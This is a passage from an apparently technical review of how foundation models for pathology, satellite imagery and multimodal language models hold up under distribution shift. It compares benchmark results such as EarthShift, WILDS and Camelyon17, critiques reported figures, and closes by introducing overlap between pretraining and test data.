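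Sharma and Tapadiva's experiments with DinoBloom, a blood-cell model, suggest why recolouring is not enough. The model's features barely changed when the researchers altered the stain artificially, but it still failed on images from other equipment. On those images, the main change they could measure was a shift in the average value of each feature.

Subtracting the new average to correct for a shift can go wrong when the mix of classes changes. Suppose one feature is +1 for neutrophils and −1 for lymphocytes (two types of white blood cell), and a probe separates them at 0. A new scanner adds 3, making the values 4 and 2. If 90% of the new cells are neutrophils, the overall average is 3.8, and subtracting it gives 0.2 and −1.8, which leaves the neutrophils almost on the boundary. The mean of the two class averages is 3, and subtracting that instead restores +1 and −1.

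The true classes are unknown at a new site, so Sharma and Tapadiva use the probe's own predictions to form the class averages:

$$z=\frac{x-\bar\mu}{\bar\sigma},\qquad \bar\mu=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mu_c$$

Here $x$ is a cell's feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the average vector of the new cells that the probe assigns to class $c$, $C$ is the set of predicted classes, and $\bar\sigma$ is the spread within classes.

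This raised macro F1 by an average of 0.059 across 18 combinations of collection and class mix, and the average over encoders rose in all 18. The plain correction lowered macro F1 by 0.07 with a realistic mix of blood cells. Even the better method's gain is modest, given that the models had lost between a third and nearly three quarters of their score. The calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.29, compared with 0.004 on the original equipment.

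Developers can also retrain the pathology model itself. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned ten models and raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87, with no loss on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) retrains the model on matched images of the same tissue. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, apply a similar contrastive loss while training for a particular task. Thiringer and colleagues point out that this last approach leaves the pathology model's own features unchanged, so the training must be repeated for each new task, with slides from several scanners.

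Adding a few labelled slides from the new source to the training set may be a simpler way to improve performance. In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024), classifiers improved rapidly once their training set included even a small share of slides from the second site. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* reports a similar benefit for soft tissue tumours from a few slides with varied stains. In the original WILDS experiments, a single slide from the test hospital also helped considerably.

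## Models pretrained on satellite images and the EarthShift tests

Web data contains few satellite images, so researchers have built specialized models for earth observation. Some are image-text models that work like CLIP and can classify images given only the class names. Others learn from images alone and need labelled examples before they can classify, but many can use measurements that CLIP cannot, such as infrared and radar.

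### Captions for pictures from above

RemoteCLIP, GeoRSCLIP and SkyCLIP are CLIP models trained further on captioned overhead images. Few people write captions for such images, so the developers had to produce most of them. RemoteCLIP's developers turned the object labels in existing datasets into sentences, so the caption for a picture with three labelled aeroplanes mentions three aeroplanes. SkyCLIP's developers used the OpenStreetMap entries for each image's location, and GeoRSCLIP's used a captioning model for part of their five million images. This training supplies overhead views paired with names, which are rare in general CLIP's training data.

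Some evidence suggests that training with text also makes these models less sensitive to poor image quality. *REOBench* (2025) tests earth-observation models on six tasks with twelve kinds of artificial image corruption. The performance of all the main types of model declined significantly, but image-text models declined less, particularly on tasks that combine images and text. However, testing on artificially corrupted images is different from testing on images from a new region or satellite.

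### Reconstructing and matching satellite data

Many image-only models learn by reconstruction. Training hides some patches of an image, and the network predicts them from the rest. If $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the true content of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ the prediction, a typical loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\|\hat{x}_i-x_i\|^2$$

Prithvi, Clay and TerraMind mainly learn this way, though some models predict a compressed version of the patch instead of its pixels. Others, such as Panopticon and the satellite version of DINOv3, learn by matching a teacher network's output, as the pathology models UNI and Virchow2 do.

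The two approaches can produce quite different features from the same images. *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (Mocharla and Patel, 2026) compared small vision transformers trained on the same satellite images, using a linear model to predict temperature, rainfall and other weather variables from their features. The features from DINO, a matching method, accounted for half of the variation in these variables (an R² of 0.50). Those from a reconstruction method had an R² of −0.43, which is worse than always predicting the average. Yet the networks performed similarly on ordinary benchmark tasks, so models with similar scores on such tasks can still differ greatly in what they have learned.

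*geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 models under the same conditions and found that whether pretraining on satellite images helps depends on the input. General vision models were competitive on ordinary colour images, while satellite models did better on multispectral images, which record infrared and other bands as well as visible light. On a flood-mapping task with multispectral images, the satellite model OlmoEarth scored 88.8 and the general model DINOv3 scored 76.3. The score is mean intersection over union, which measures the overlap between predicted and true areas. On a land-cover task with detailed colour images, OlmoEarth scored 43.4 and DINOv3 scored 52.7.

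DINOv3 allows a closer comparison because it includes two versions of the same large network, one trained on web images and the other on satellite images. Over 14 mapping tasks, the web version averaged 64.5 and the satellite version 64.2. These scores make it less surprising that satellite pretraining gave no clear advantage under shift either, although they do not measure robustness.

### EarthShift

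Doerksen and Kerner (2026) built *EarthShift*, a benchmark of 11 tasks with paired datasets. They train a model on one dataset of a pair and compare its score on held-out images from that dataset with its score on the other dataset. The two datasets may differ in source, period, place or sensor, and the benchmark covers five types of shift in all.

*EarthShift* (2026) tested eight earth-observation models alongside general vision models and fully supervised networks trained on the task. The earth-observation models did about 20% worse out of distribution, whatever their architecture, size, pretraining or fine-tuning method. The first version of the paper reported an average drop of 15–20%. The earth-observation models were about as robust as the general vision models and the fully supervised networks.

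This agrees with Miller and colleagues' results on FMoW, where networks with and without ImageNet pretraining lay on the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. A pretrained model can still be the better choice if its in-distribution accuracy is higher.

The average also hides differences between types of shift. With full fine-tuning, each of the three most robust models ranked first on at least one type, but none did so on more than two. *RSPDBench* (2026), which simulates defects in satellite products, found that models that ranked high under blur and noise tended to rank low when the brightness scale of the image changed. For a user who expects a new sensor, results for that shift are therefore more useful than the overall average.

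### What the robustness score measures

Doerksen and Kerner rank models by a score they call effective robustness and write as $\rho$. Taori and colleagues use the same name and symbol for their measure, but EarthShift's project page gives no formula, so the two may be calculated differently. The 20% figure differs from Taori and colleagues' measure because it compares OOD performance directly with ID performance, without a baseline curve.

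*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) trained three networks on RESISC45, starting from ImageNet weights, and tested them on UCMerced, an independently collected set of aerial images. It used only the classes that appear in both datasets.

The last column of the table applies Taori and colleagues' formula with an illustrative baseline curve, $\text{logit}(\beta(x))=\text{logit}(x)-2.32$, which passes through ResNet-18.

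| Network | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | Relative loss (%) | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.21 | 84.37 | 14.1 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.42 | 88.16 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.84 | 91.47 | 7.5 | 2.1 |

For ViT-B/16, the logit of the ID accuracy is 4.45. Subtracting 2.32 gives 2.13, which corresponds to a predicted OOD accuracy of 89.3%. The network's actual OOD accuracy was 91.47%, so its $\rho$ is 2.1 points.

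ViT-B/16 is clearly more robust than ResNet-50 by relative loss, but the two are level on $\rho$ because the baseline predicts higher OOD accuracy for a network with higher ID accuracy. The value of $\rho$ is also sensitive to small changes in ID accuracy when ID accuracy is this close to 100%. If ViT-B/16's ID accuracy were 0.1 points lower, its $\rho$ would rise by 0.8 points.

All three networks lost less than EarthShift's average loss of 20%, and on AID, another set of aerial images, they lost 5% to 10%. Both tests use ordinary colour images and easily recognizable classes, so they are probably easier than many of EarthShift's tests.

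Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that pairing datasets from different sources changes several things at once. The new images may come from other places and sensors, and their labellers may have defined the classes differently. Some of the drop in performance could therefore come from harder images or inconsistent labels. WILDS partly avoids this problem with FMoW, because all the images and labels come from one collection.

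### New regions

Geography is the best-studied of these shifts. *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2026) introduces DSGR, a dataset for testing classifiers on parts of the world missing from their training data, particularly Africa and Oceania.

Recent domain generalization methods, which are training algorithms meant to help a model work on unseen sources, all performed similarly and weakly on DSGR. Ordinary training starting from CLIP did better than even the newest of them. This suggests that a better starting model helps more than a specialized algorithm. Koh and colleagues similarly found that such algorithms gave no clear gain on WILDS. The DSGR result is weaker evidence that the algorithms are useless, since some of them might also improve on ordinary training when both start from CLIP.

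*MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pretraining on satellite data helps in a region with no labels. It has five tasks, with data collected from around the world. Models estimate vegetation mass and three soil properties, and predict which of 100 mammal species live in an area. All the African data forms the OOD test set. The rest is split at random, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and ID testing.

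Each example covers about 1.6 square kilometres and comes with 12 types of data, including optical images, radar, elevation and climate. Gordon and colleagues tested eight pretrained models. Pretraining tended to help when labels were scarce, but all the models generalized poorly to Africa. With enough labelled data, a network trained from scratch on several data types was competitive with the pretrained models.

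"Scarce" training data means far fewer examples for the soil nitrogen task than for FMoW. The soil task has 5,643 examples in total, so its smallest training set, 5% of the training data, has fewer than 200. Training sets this small are realistic for soil, because someone has to collect and analyse each sample.

The drop in Africa probably has more than one cause. The landscape looks different, and the same kind of landscape can also have a different correct answer. For example, two grasslands may look the same from orbit but have different mammals, and no improvement in image features would fix that. The ID test may also be somewhat easy, since a random split can put neighbouring areas in both the training and test sets.

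Gordon and colleagues propose a method that adapts a model to each new place without labels:

1. During training, the network learns the task and also learns to reconstruct all 12 types of data from its features.
2. At a new location, it reconstructs those data types again, and the errors show how poorly its features fit the place.
3. The encoder's weights are adjusted to reduce the errors, with each data type counting equally, and the network then makes its prediction.

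With this method, a pretrained model can benefit from elevation or climate data even if it accepts only optical images. The method can improve every tested model on both test sets. Adapting to groups of nearby locations worked as a compromise between adapting to each location separately, which is noisy, and adapting to the whole test set at once.

To test whether pretraining on images from the target region helps, Kaur, Purohit and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrain Where?*, pretrained models on global data and on each continent separately. The model pretrained on European images did best on both global and local tests, beating the models pretrained on the continents being tested. Adding African images to a pretraining set may therefore do little by itself for performance in Africa, although labelled African examples for the task could still help a great deal.

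As with CLIP, users of a satellite model must choose whether to freeze it or fine-tune it. *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (2026) compares the two approaches for mapping farm fields in different regions. In earlier comparisons, the fine-tuned model often had a larger output network, which could account for its lead. With equal output networks, the frozen models remained competitive in every region except Kenya, where their AUROC was 0.10 to 0.12 lower. Kenya had only 155 training images, and about 0.1% of the pixels were positive examples.

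### Does confidence stay reliable?

People who use satellite maps after a flood or a fire often can't check them, so they need to know how far to trust each prediction. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured this for 16 frozen encoders with classifiers trained on their features. Their main measure is expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into $B$ groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

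$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in group $b$. If a model is 94% confident in each of 100 predictions and gets 50 of them right, its error is 0.44.

On two datasets of colour images, satellite encoders and general encoders were almost equally well calibrated under normal conditions, with calibration errors of 0.023 and 0.024. Under heavy simulated cloud, the error rose to 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the general ones. Accuracy fell for both groups, and satellite pretraining did not make it more stable.

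*Beyond Accuracy* links the overconfidence to the stability of the features. Clouds changed the satellite encoders' features less than the general encoders' features, but removed just as much information about the correct class. The features still resembled those the classifier was trained on, so it gave a confident answer. Stable features did not indicate a robust model here, as was also the case for tissue slides from different scanners.

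The training method could explain part of the difference between the satellite and general encoders, because six of the seven general encoders learned from labelled photographs, while most of the satellite encoders learned by reconstruction. The shifts were simulated defects in images of the same places, so calibration might behave differently in a new region.

Standard corrections did not solve the problem. Rescaling the models' confidence and averaging several classifiers could not offset the rise in error. A Gaussian process classifier roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Letting the models decline to answer when their confidence was low did not help either, because under the heaviest cloud they still classified nearly every image, with an average accuracy of 15%.

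A shift may be easier to detect from a batch of images than from single images. In Almansour and Tonguz's tests with ResNet-18, the network's confidence separated single UCMerced images from RESISC45 images with an AUROC of only 0.72. One statistical test that compared the features of 16 images at once with those of the training data detected the shift consistently. Such a test can show that the data has changed, but not how much accuracy has been lost.

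### Why nobody knows which model is best

Kerner also co-wrote a broader criticism of the field, *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers audited 152 papers and found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a score for the same model, benchmark and type of evaluation. The scores differed by at least 5 points in 47 cases and by at least 10 in 18. For example, one paper reported a score of 30.1 for the CROMA model on mapping cashew plantations, and another reported 62.2.

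Most scores agreed closely, with a median difference of 0.1 points. But papers sometimes copy results from one another, so some scores may agree only because they were copied. Comparisons are rare because the 152 papers used 401 different benchmarks. 39% of the papers released no model weights, so nobody else can test those models directly.

*geo-eval-harness* shows that seemingly minor evaluation choices can change models' scores and rankings. Using a linear probe instead of a classifier that looks up the most similar training images raised scores by 15.3 points on average and reversed the order of about one pair of models in five. Changing how pixel values are scaled moved scores by up to 37.5 points. Even with everything held constant, when two of the ten best classification models were compared on a single dataset, their 95% confidence intervals overlapped 73% of the time.

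The same problem affects claims about robustness. If one paper reports a 15% loss for its model and another reports 20% for a rival, the difference could easily come from scaling or the choice of classifier. EarthShift's comparisons are more informative because one team ran all the models. Pretraining data is harder to control for, since 94 of the 126 papers that describe theirs used a combination found in no other paper. FMoW is itself one of the most common pretraining sets, which complicates its use as a test of these models. (The section on overlap between pretraining and test data returns to this.)

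## Multimodal language models as image classifiers

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. In LLaVA, a widely used open model, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small trained network converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model then writes an answer. Unlike CLIP, which always picks one of the class descriptions the user supplies, an MLLM can write any text, so the user has to ask for one of the listed classes and then match the answer to a label.

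### From a written answer to a label

Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used a typical prompt, with a question about what is in the image, a list of class names, and a template with fields for the answer, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the reasoning. They scored only the answer field. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4V was shown a painting of a skeleton playing a guitar and described the guitar correctly, but it entered "person" as its answer, which counted as wrong.

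An MLLM can also decline to answer, give a label that is not on the list or depart from the template, and sometimes the query fails. The score can depend heavily on how researchers count these cases. Han and colleagues excluded failed queries from the total. In a sample of 180 Camelyon17 patches, 139 queries were completed and GPT-4V answered 72 of them correctly, an accuracy of 51.8%. Counting the 41 failed queries as wrong would lower this to 40.0%.

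MLLMs have more trouble when the prompt lists many classes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 14 models, including CLIP, on 20 datasets. On iWildCam, with 206 classes in the prompt, eight of the MLLMs scored 0.0%, although random guessing would give about 0.5%. Terra Incognita, Beery and colleagues' set of camera-trap photographs from the American Southwest, has only about ten classes, and the same eight models scored between 33% and 66% on it. These models could evidently recognize some animals in camera-trap photographs, so the long list probably caused much of the failure on iWildCam.

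*GeoVision Labeler* (2025) classifies satellite images by having one model describe the picture and another match the description to a class. On RESISC45, the small model Kosmos-2 wrote the descriptions and GPT-4o chose the class. Accuracy was 56.5% when Kosmos-2 was not given the class list and 35.2% when it was. Both scores are well below the 71.6% that Radford and colleagues reported for zero-shot CLIP.

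*Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (Fabian, Miao and colleagues, 2023) follows the same plan for animals, with a method called WildMatch. GPT-4 compares the description of a photograph with summaries of Wikipedia articles about each species. Ordinary MLLMs wrote poor descriptions, sometimes inventing colours in black-and-white night pictures, so Fabian and colleagues trained one to describe animals as experts do. If the list of species is too long for the prompt, GPT-4 chooses the class first (such as mammals), then the order, family, genus and species. Errors add up over these five choices, so if each were right 90% of the time, the species would be right only 59% of the time.

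Without a list of candidates, MLLMs can also name species that do not exist. When Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues asked four small MLLMs for a species name without giving them a list, 5.9% to 9.6% of the responses were invented but well-formed Latin names. A list of local species makes such names easy to reject.

### GPT-4V and Gemini on the WILDS tasks in 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested early versions of GPT-4V and Google's Gemini, which newer models have long since replaced. Shortly before, Han and colleagues tested the same versions on about 1,800 images per task. The table shows zero-shot accuracy in percent.

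| Model | iWildCam, Zhang | iWildCam, Han | FMoW, Zhang | FMoW, Han | Camelyon17, Zhang | Camelyon17, Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 68.2 | 34.3 | 26.8 | 27.1 | 50.2 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4V | 52.3 | 26.5 | 22.0 | 23.8 | 46.2 | 51.3 |
| CLIP | 29.6 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 16.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 |
| LLaVA | 5.4 | 1.4 | 14.8 | 14.7 | 50.8 | 50.8 |

Both groups found that Gemini and GPT-4V were much better than CLIP on camera traps, only slightly better on satellite images, and no better than guessing on tumour tissue. (CLIP's scores differ partly because Han and colleagues used the smaller ViT-B/16.)

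Zhang and colleagues' claim that GPT-4V and Gemini beat the previous best methods on iWildCam is doubtful, partly because both models scored about twice as high in their test as in Han and colleagues' test. Sampling error can't explain a difference this large, since even a test on 300 images would have a margin of error of only about 5 points. The choice of photographs is a more likely cause, because Han and colleagues drew samples from every class, which gives rare species more weight than a plain random sample would.

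Gemini's 68.2% is an accuracy, so it can't be compared with the macro F1 of about 46 that the best fine-tuned CLIP models of the time reached on new cameras. Even the ordinary WILDS network has an accuracy of 71.6% on new cameras, slightly higher than Gemini's. But the two tests use different images and class lists (WILDS has 182 classes), so these results don't show that either model is better.

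A comparison by Han and colleagues also suggests that multimodal language models had roughly caught up with trained models on camera-trap images. On Terra Incognita, Gemini scored 51.9% and the best of 20 trained methods scored 52.9%. On DomainNet, Gemini scored 75.4% and the best trained method scored 50.8%.

Accuracy also depends on how many classes the prompt lists. Gemini's zero-shot accuracy rose from 68.2% to 92.5% on a simplified version of iWildCam with balanced classes, apparently just two. An MLLM's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the list of candidate classes.

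On FMoW, all the scores are far below the 53.0% average accuracy of the ordinary WILDS network on later satellite images.

Han and colleagues also tested GPT-4V and Gemini on only the Camelyon17 patches that CLIP had misclassified, and both models classified all of them correctly. This is probably because the models gave nearly every patch the same label. If CLIP labels every patch normal, its mistakes are all tumours, and a model that labels every patch a tumour gets them all right. On a balanced sample, CLIP and that model would each score 50%.

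### CLIP's odd score on Terra Incognita

Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 13.3% for CLIP on Terra Incognita, close to chance for about ten classes. The same model scored 29.6% on iWildCam, even though it had to choose among 206 classes. Han and colleagues report 21.4% on Terra Incognita for the smaller CLIP model. Santamaria and colleagues got 39.1% and 34.7% on two sets of photographs from the same collection, with 16 classes. Their photographs were cropped to the animal, which may explain much of the difference. The wording of the class names could also matter.

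The low score affects one of Zhang and colleagues' conclusions. They found that larger CLIP models did worse on Terra Incognita and took this as a sign that better image encoders alone do not help under shift. But on iWildCam, the larger OpenAI models do better.

MLLM scores on this collection vary just as much. GPT-4V scored 61.9% in one test and 45.9% in another, and its successor, GPT-4o, scored 29.3% in a third.

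### Are the features or the labels the problem?

Zhang and colleagues considered three explanations for why these models failed on tissue and other specialist images: the model cannot interpret the class names, its image features are too poor, or its features are good but it has not learned which features go with which label. They favour the third, which they call a mapping deficiency.

To test the first explanation, they added background to the prompts. For Camelyon17, they added that tumour cells may be larger and have irregular shapes and nuclei. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 50.6%, and GPT-4V's fell by 3.2 points. On some other tasks the changes were large but inconsistent. LLaVA gained 26 points on photographs of skin lesions, while GPT-4V lost 24. GPT-4V also fell to 5% or less on two tasks with only two classes, where guessing gives 50%, so it had probably stopped giving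 usable answers. These results make it unlikely that explaining the classes better would have solved the problem, but they are not a clean measure of understanding.

For the second explanation, they trained a linear probe on CLIP's image features.

| Task | Linear probe on CLIP (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | GPT-4V (%) | Gemini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 84.0 | 21.9 | 53.0 | 41.0 |
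| Chest X-rays (NIH-Chest) | 74.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 100.0 | 21.1 | 22.0 | 26.8 |

They argue that CLIP's encoder is weaker than those of most modern MLLMs, so if its features are good enough, the MLLMs' features should be too. A perfect score on FMoW is implausible, though, given that Wortsman and colleagues reached only about 73% on images from the training years after fine-tuning all of a large CLIP model. Perhaps the probe's test images overlapped with its training images, or the test used only a few classes. The general point is more credible than the numbers, because other linear probes have also done much better than zero-shot CLIP on satellite and tissue images.

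Probing CLIP also doesn't show whether the information survives inside the MLLM. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) probed an MLLM's own internal states, though on a different problem. It used pairs of simulated videos in which a small change, such as a wall in front of the action, makes the outcome impossible to know. Linear probes on Qwen3-VL 8B separated answerable from unanswerable videos with an AUROC of up to 0.91, but the model's answers identified only 28% of the unanswerable ones. Adding a suitable vector to one layer's states made the model abstain more or less often, which shows that the information could affect its answers. This supports the idea that an MLLM's answers can fail to use what its features contain, although the experiments did not involve species names or a shift between cameras.

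Pramono and colleagues also found that newer models seldom express uncertainty unless the prompt gives them that option. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable questions under an ordinary prompt and 83% when told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. With that instruction, it wrongly declined only 4.2% of answerable questions. An MLLM prompt for blurred night photographs should probably include the same instruction.

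### Example images in the prompt

If the model lacks the link between features and labels, a few labelled images in the prompt might supply it. This method, called in-context learning, does not change the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues tried it with two, four and eight examples, again in the simplified setting with balanced classes.

| Model and task | No examples (%) | Two (%) | Four (%) | Eight (%) |
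|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, iWildCam | 63.4 | 78.0 | 92.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemini, iWildCam | 92.5 | 94.6 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| GPT-4V, Camelyon17 | 48.4 | 47.4 | 57.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemini, Camelyon17 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 53.7 | 51.5 |

Examples helped GPT-4V greatly on camera traps but helped neither model much on tissue. The tissue result fits the diagnosis poorly, since tissue was one of the tasks the diagnosis was meant to explain. Eight patches may be too few to show how tumour differs from normal tissue.

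These examples came from the same source as the test images. A user with a new camera would often have labelled images only from older cameras, so Zhang and colleagues also tested several kinds of mismatch between the examples and the test images.

On iWildCam, eight examples from a different domain raised GPT-4V's accuracy by 28.8 points, compared with 36.6 points for eight examples from the same source.

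A mismatch in class proportions was more harmful. Gemini's accuracy on three sets of chest images fell by 4 to 13 points when it was given seven examples of one class and one of the other, instead of four of each. GPT-4V's accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points on two of the sets but hardly changed, or improved slightly, on the third. Picking examples at random from a camera that mostly photographs deer would produce this kind of imbalance.

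Examples in the prompt can also suggest a misleading cue, such as the background. In one test on iWildCam, the prompt showed two species, each at a different camera, and the test images swapped the cameras. Gemini's accuracy fell from 92.9% without examples to 78.6% with two, but recovered to 93.6% with eight. GPT-4V improved from 80.0% without examples to 88.0% with eight. On camera traps, such cues harmed only Gemini, and mostly when the prompt had very few examples, though Zhang and colleagues warn that they pose a substantial threat.

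### Choosing better examples

In *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether the choice of examples explains the weak results on tissue images. They gave Gemini one labelled patch from another hospital before each Camelyon17 test patch.

| How they chose the example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No example | 54.2 |
| At random | 53.9 |
| Most similar by CLIP's features | 59.9 |
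| Most similar by the features of an encoder trained on the other hospitals | 62.8 |

On skin lesions, accuracy fell from 32.6% to 25.7% with a random example, and to 28.7% even with the most similar example by CLIP's features. Only examples chosen by the trained encoder helped, raising accuracy to 40.9%.

Gemini's accuracy on Camelyon17 rose by 34 points, to about 88%, when it was given seven examples chosen by the trained encoder. But an ordinary classifier that Zhou, Han and colleagues fine-tuned on patches from the same hospitals came within 1.4 points of this without any language model. The encoder had learned to place patches of the same class close together, so most of the seven examples probably had the same label as the patch being classified, and Gemini could do well by repeating the most common label. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from training the encoder.

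They also estimate that ideal examples could raise accuracy at one hospital by 40 points, because 73 of 77 patches could be classified correctly with a suitable choice among 50 examples. This estimate is a poor guide to what is possible, because in a task with two classes, 50 random guesses per patch would almost certainly include at least one correct answer for every patch.

Another option is to give the model many more examples. Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to almost 2,000 labelled images. The table shows accuracy without examples and with the number of examples that worked best.

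| Task | Test images | GPT-4o, none (%) | GPT-4o, best (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, none (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 100 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Terra Incognita | 270 | 29.3 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 66.7 |
| EuroSAT | 300 | 55.4 | 84.2 | 36.2 | 74.2 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored well above chance on Camelyon17 even without examples. The test used only 100 patches, which gives a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, but that is too small to explain scores of 77% and 71%. The failure on tumour tissue that Zhang and colleagues reported in February 2024 therefore no longer held a few months later.

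The scores with examples in the prompt are somewhat too high, because Jiang and colleagues used the test results to pick the best number of examples. On EuroSAT, even with up to 1,000 examples, both models stayed well below the 97.1% that a linear probe on an ordinary ImageNet network achieved.

The two open models in that test, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, gained nothing from examples.

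### Small models against BioCLIP

Many camera traps are in places without reliable internet, where only models that fit on a small computer are useful. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues therefore compared BioCLIP, which has about 300 million parameters, with four small MLLMs of 2 to 8 billion parameters. All the models chose from the same list of 96 species.

| Model | Clean photographs (%) | Camera traps (%) | Loss (points) |
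|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 30.5 | 18.2 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 39.2 | 22.8 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36.7 | 25.2 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56.5 | 34.2 | 22.3 |
| BioCLIP | 89.0 | 71.0 | 18.0 |

BioCLIP is twice as accurate as the best MLLM on camera-trap photographs. It also takes about half a second per picture on a laptop, while Qwen3-VL 8B averages 30 seconds.

The scores are not quite comparable, because the MLLM scores average over three versions of each picture (the full frame, the full frame with a box around the animal, and a crop), while BioCLIP's scores are for crops only. Comparing only crops makes BioCLIP's lead slightly larger, since the best MLLM scored 32.0% on cropped camera-trap pictures. Cropping did not help the MLLMs, perhaps because it removes clues from the surroundings.

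The MLLMs also ran with their weights rounded to 4 bits, a common way to save memory that can reduce accuracy somewhat, while BioCLIP ran without rounding. BioCLIP also always names a species on the list, whereas Qwen3-VL 2B gave no answer to 48.7% of the camera-trap questions, which counted as errors. It got roughly 44% of the rest right, a higher rate than the 8B model's, although it may have answered mostly the easy ones. Qwen3-VL 8B failed to answer at most 3%, so missing answers explain almost none of its gap to BioCLIP. Measuring the effect of rounding would require a test at full precision, but rounding alone seems very unlikely to cause a loss of nearly 40 points.

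The best MLLM and BioCLIP both lost about 20 points on camera-trap pictures, and Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues conclude that the cause is poor image quality rather than a weakness specific to general models. The evidence that the losses are equal is limited, because each model was tested on only 200 photographs of each kind, and the 95% confidence interval for BioCLIP's loss runs from 10.4 to 25.6 points. The interval for Qwen3-VL 8B, 16.8 to 27.8, is about as wide as one would expect from 600 separate photographs, but there were only 200, each in three versions, so the true uncertainty is larger.

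Which model lost more also depends on the scale. Qwen3-VL 8B lost about two fifths of its correct answers, while BioCLIP lost only a fifth. On the probit scale that Miller and colleagues use, BioCLIP's drop is slightly larger, at 0.67 compared with 0.57 for Qwen3-VL 8B.

The small MLLMs' accuracy was far above the 1% expected from guessing, and they named the right order (a broad group such as carnivores or rodents) for 77% to 80% of the pictures. But their accuracy on mule deer was only 3.1%, because they confused the species with a close relative. An ecologist could perhaps use such a model for a first sorting, but not for counting species.

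### Frontier models in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no published test of a frontier model from 2025 or 2026 on camera-trap photographs. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues leave out models of 32 billion parameters or more, so their results don't show how well the largest models would do. The 2024 scores are also a poor guide, because the Camelyon17 results changed so quickly. *TerraIncognita*, a 2025 benchmark that shares its name with the camera-trap collection, tests 12 models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on pictures of insects. Its prompt allows the answer "Unknown", which would also be useful for animals that a camera has never photographed.

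*Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (2025) applies Gemini 2.5 to satellite images with more than the three visible colour bands, without training it for the task. *TEOChat* (2024) reports that its model, trained on sequences of satellite images, beat the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on several tasks that involve change over time.

However, specialized MLLMs have not replaced CLIP-style models. *Spectrally Distilled Representations Aligned with Instruction-Augmented LLMs for Satellite Imagery* (2026) found that GeoChat and EarthDial, two MLLMs for satellite images, transferred less well to EuroSAT and two other datasets than models that match images with texts. High scores for such MLLMs also need checking against their training data. For example, *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026) notes that EarthGPT was trained on EuroSAT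 and RESISC45. Its results on both are therefore in-distribution.

All the tissue scores above come from 2023 and 2024 models, and the best are close to those of specialized models. *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images* (2024) reports that GPT-4V, with example images in the prompt, reached 88.3% on PatchCamelyon, compared with 92.7% for the pathology model Virchow. Newer general models may well have closed that gap. To find out whether they also work on a new laboratory's stains, researchers would need to test them on patches from a hospital that supplied none of the examples.

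## Does overlap between pretraining and test data inflate the results?

Pretraining sets can contain hundreds of millions of images, and their developers rarely know everything in them. If a set includes images from the cameras or hospitals held out for testing, the benchmark results may overstate how well a model performs on unfamiliar data.

Overlap can take several forms. The pretraining data may contain exact copies of the test images. It may contain near-copies from the same source, such as a resized photograph, the next frame in a camera trap's burst or a neighbouring patch from the same tissue slide. Or it may contain other images of the same kind, such as camera-trap photographs from other places.

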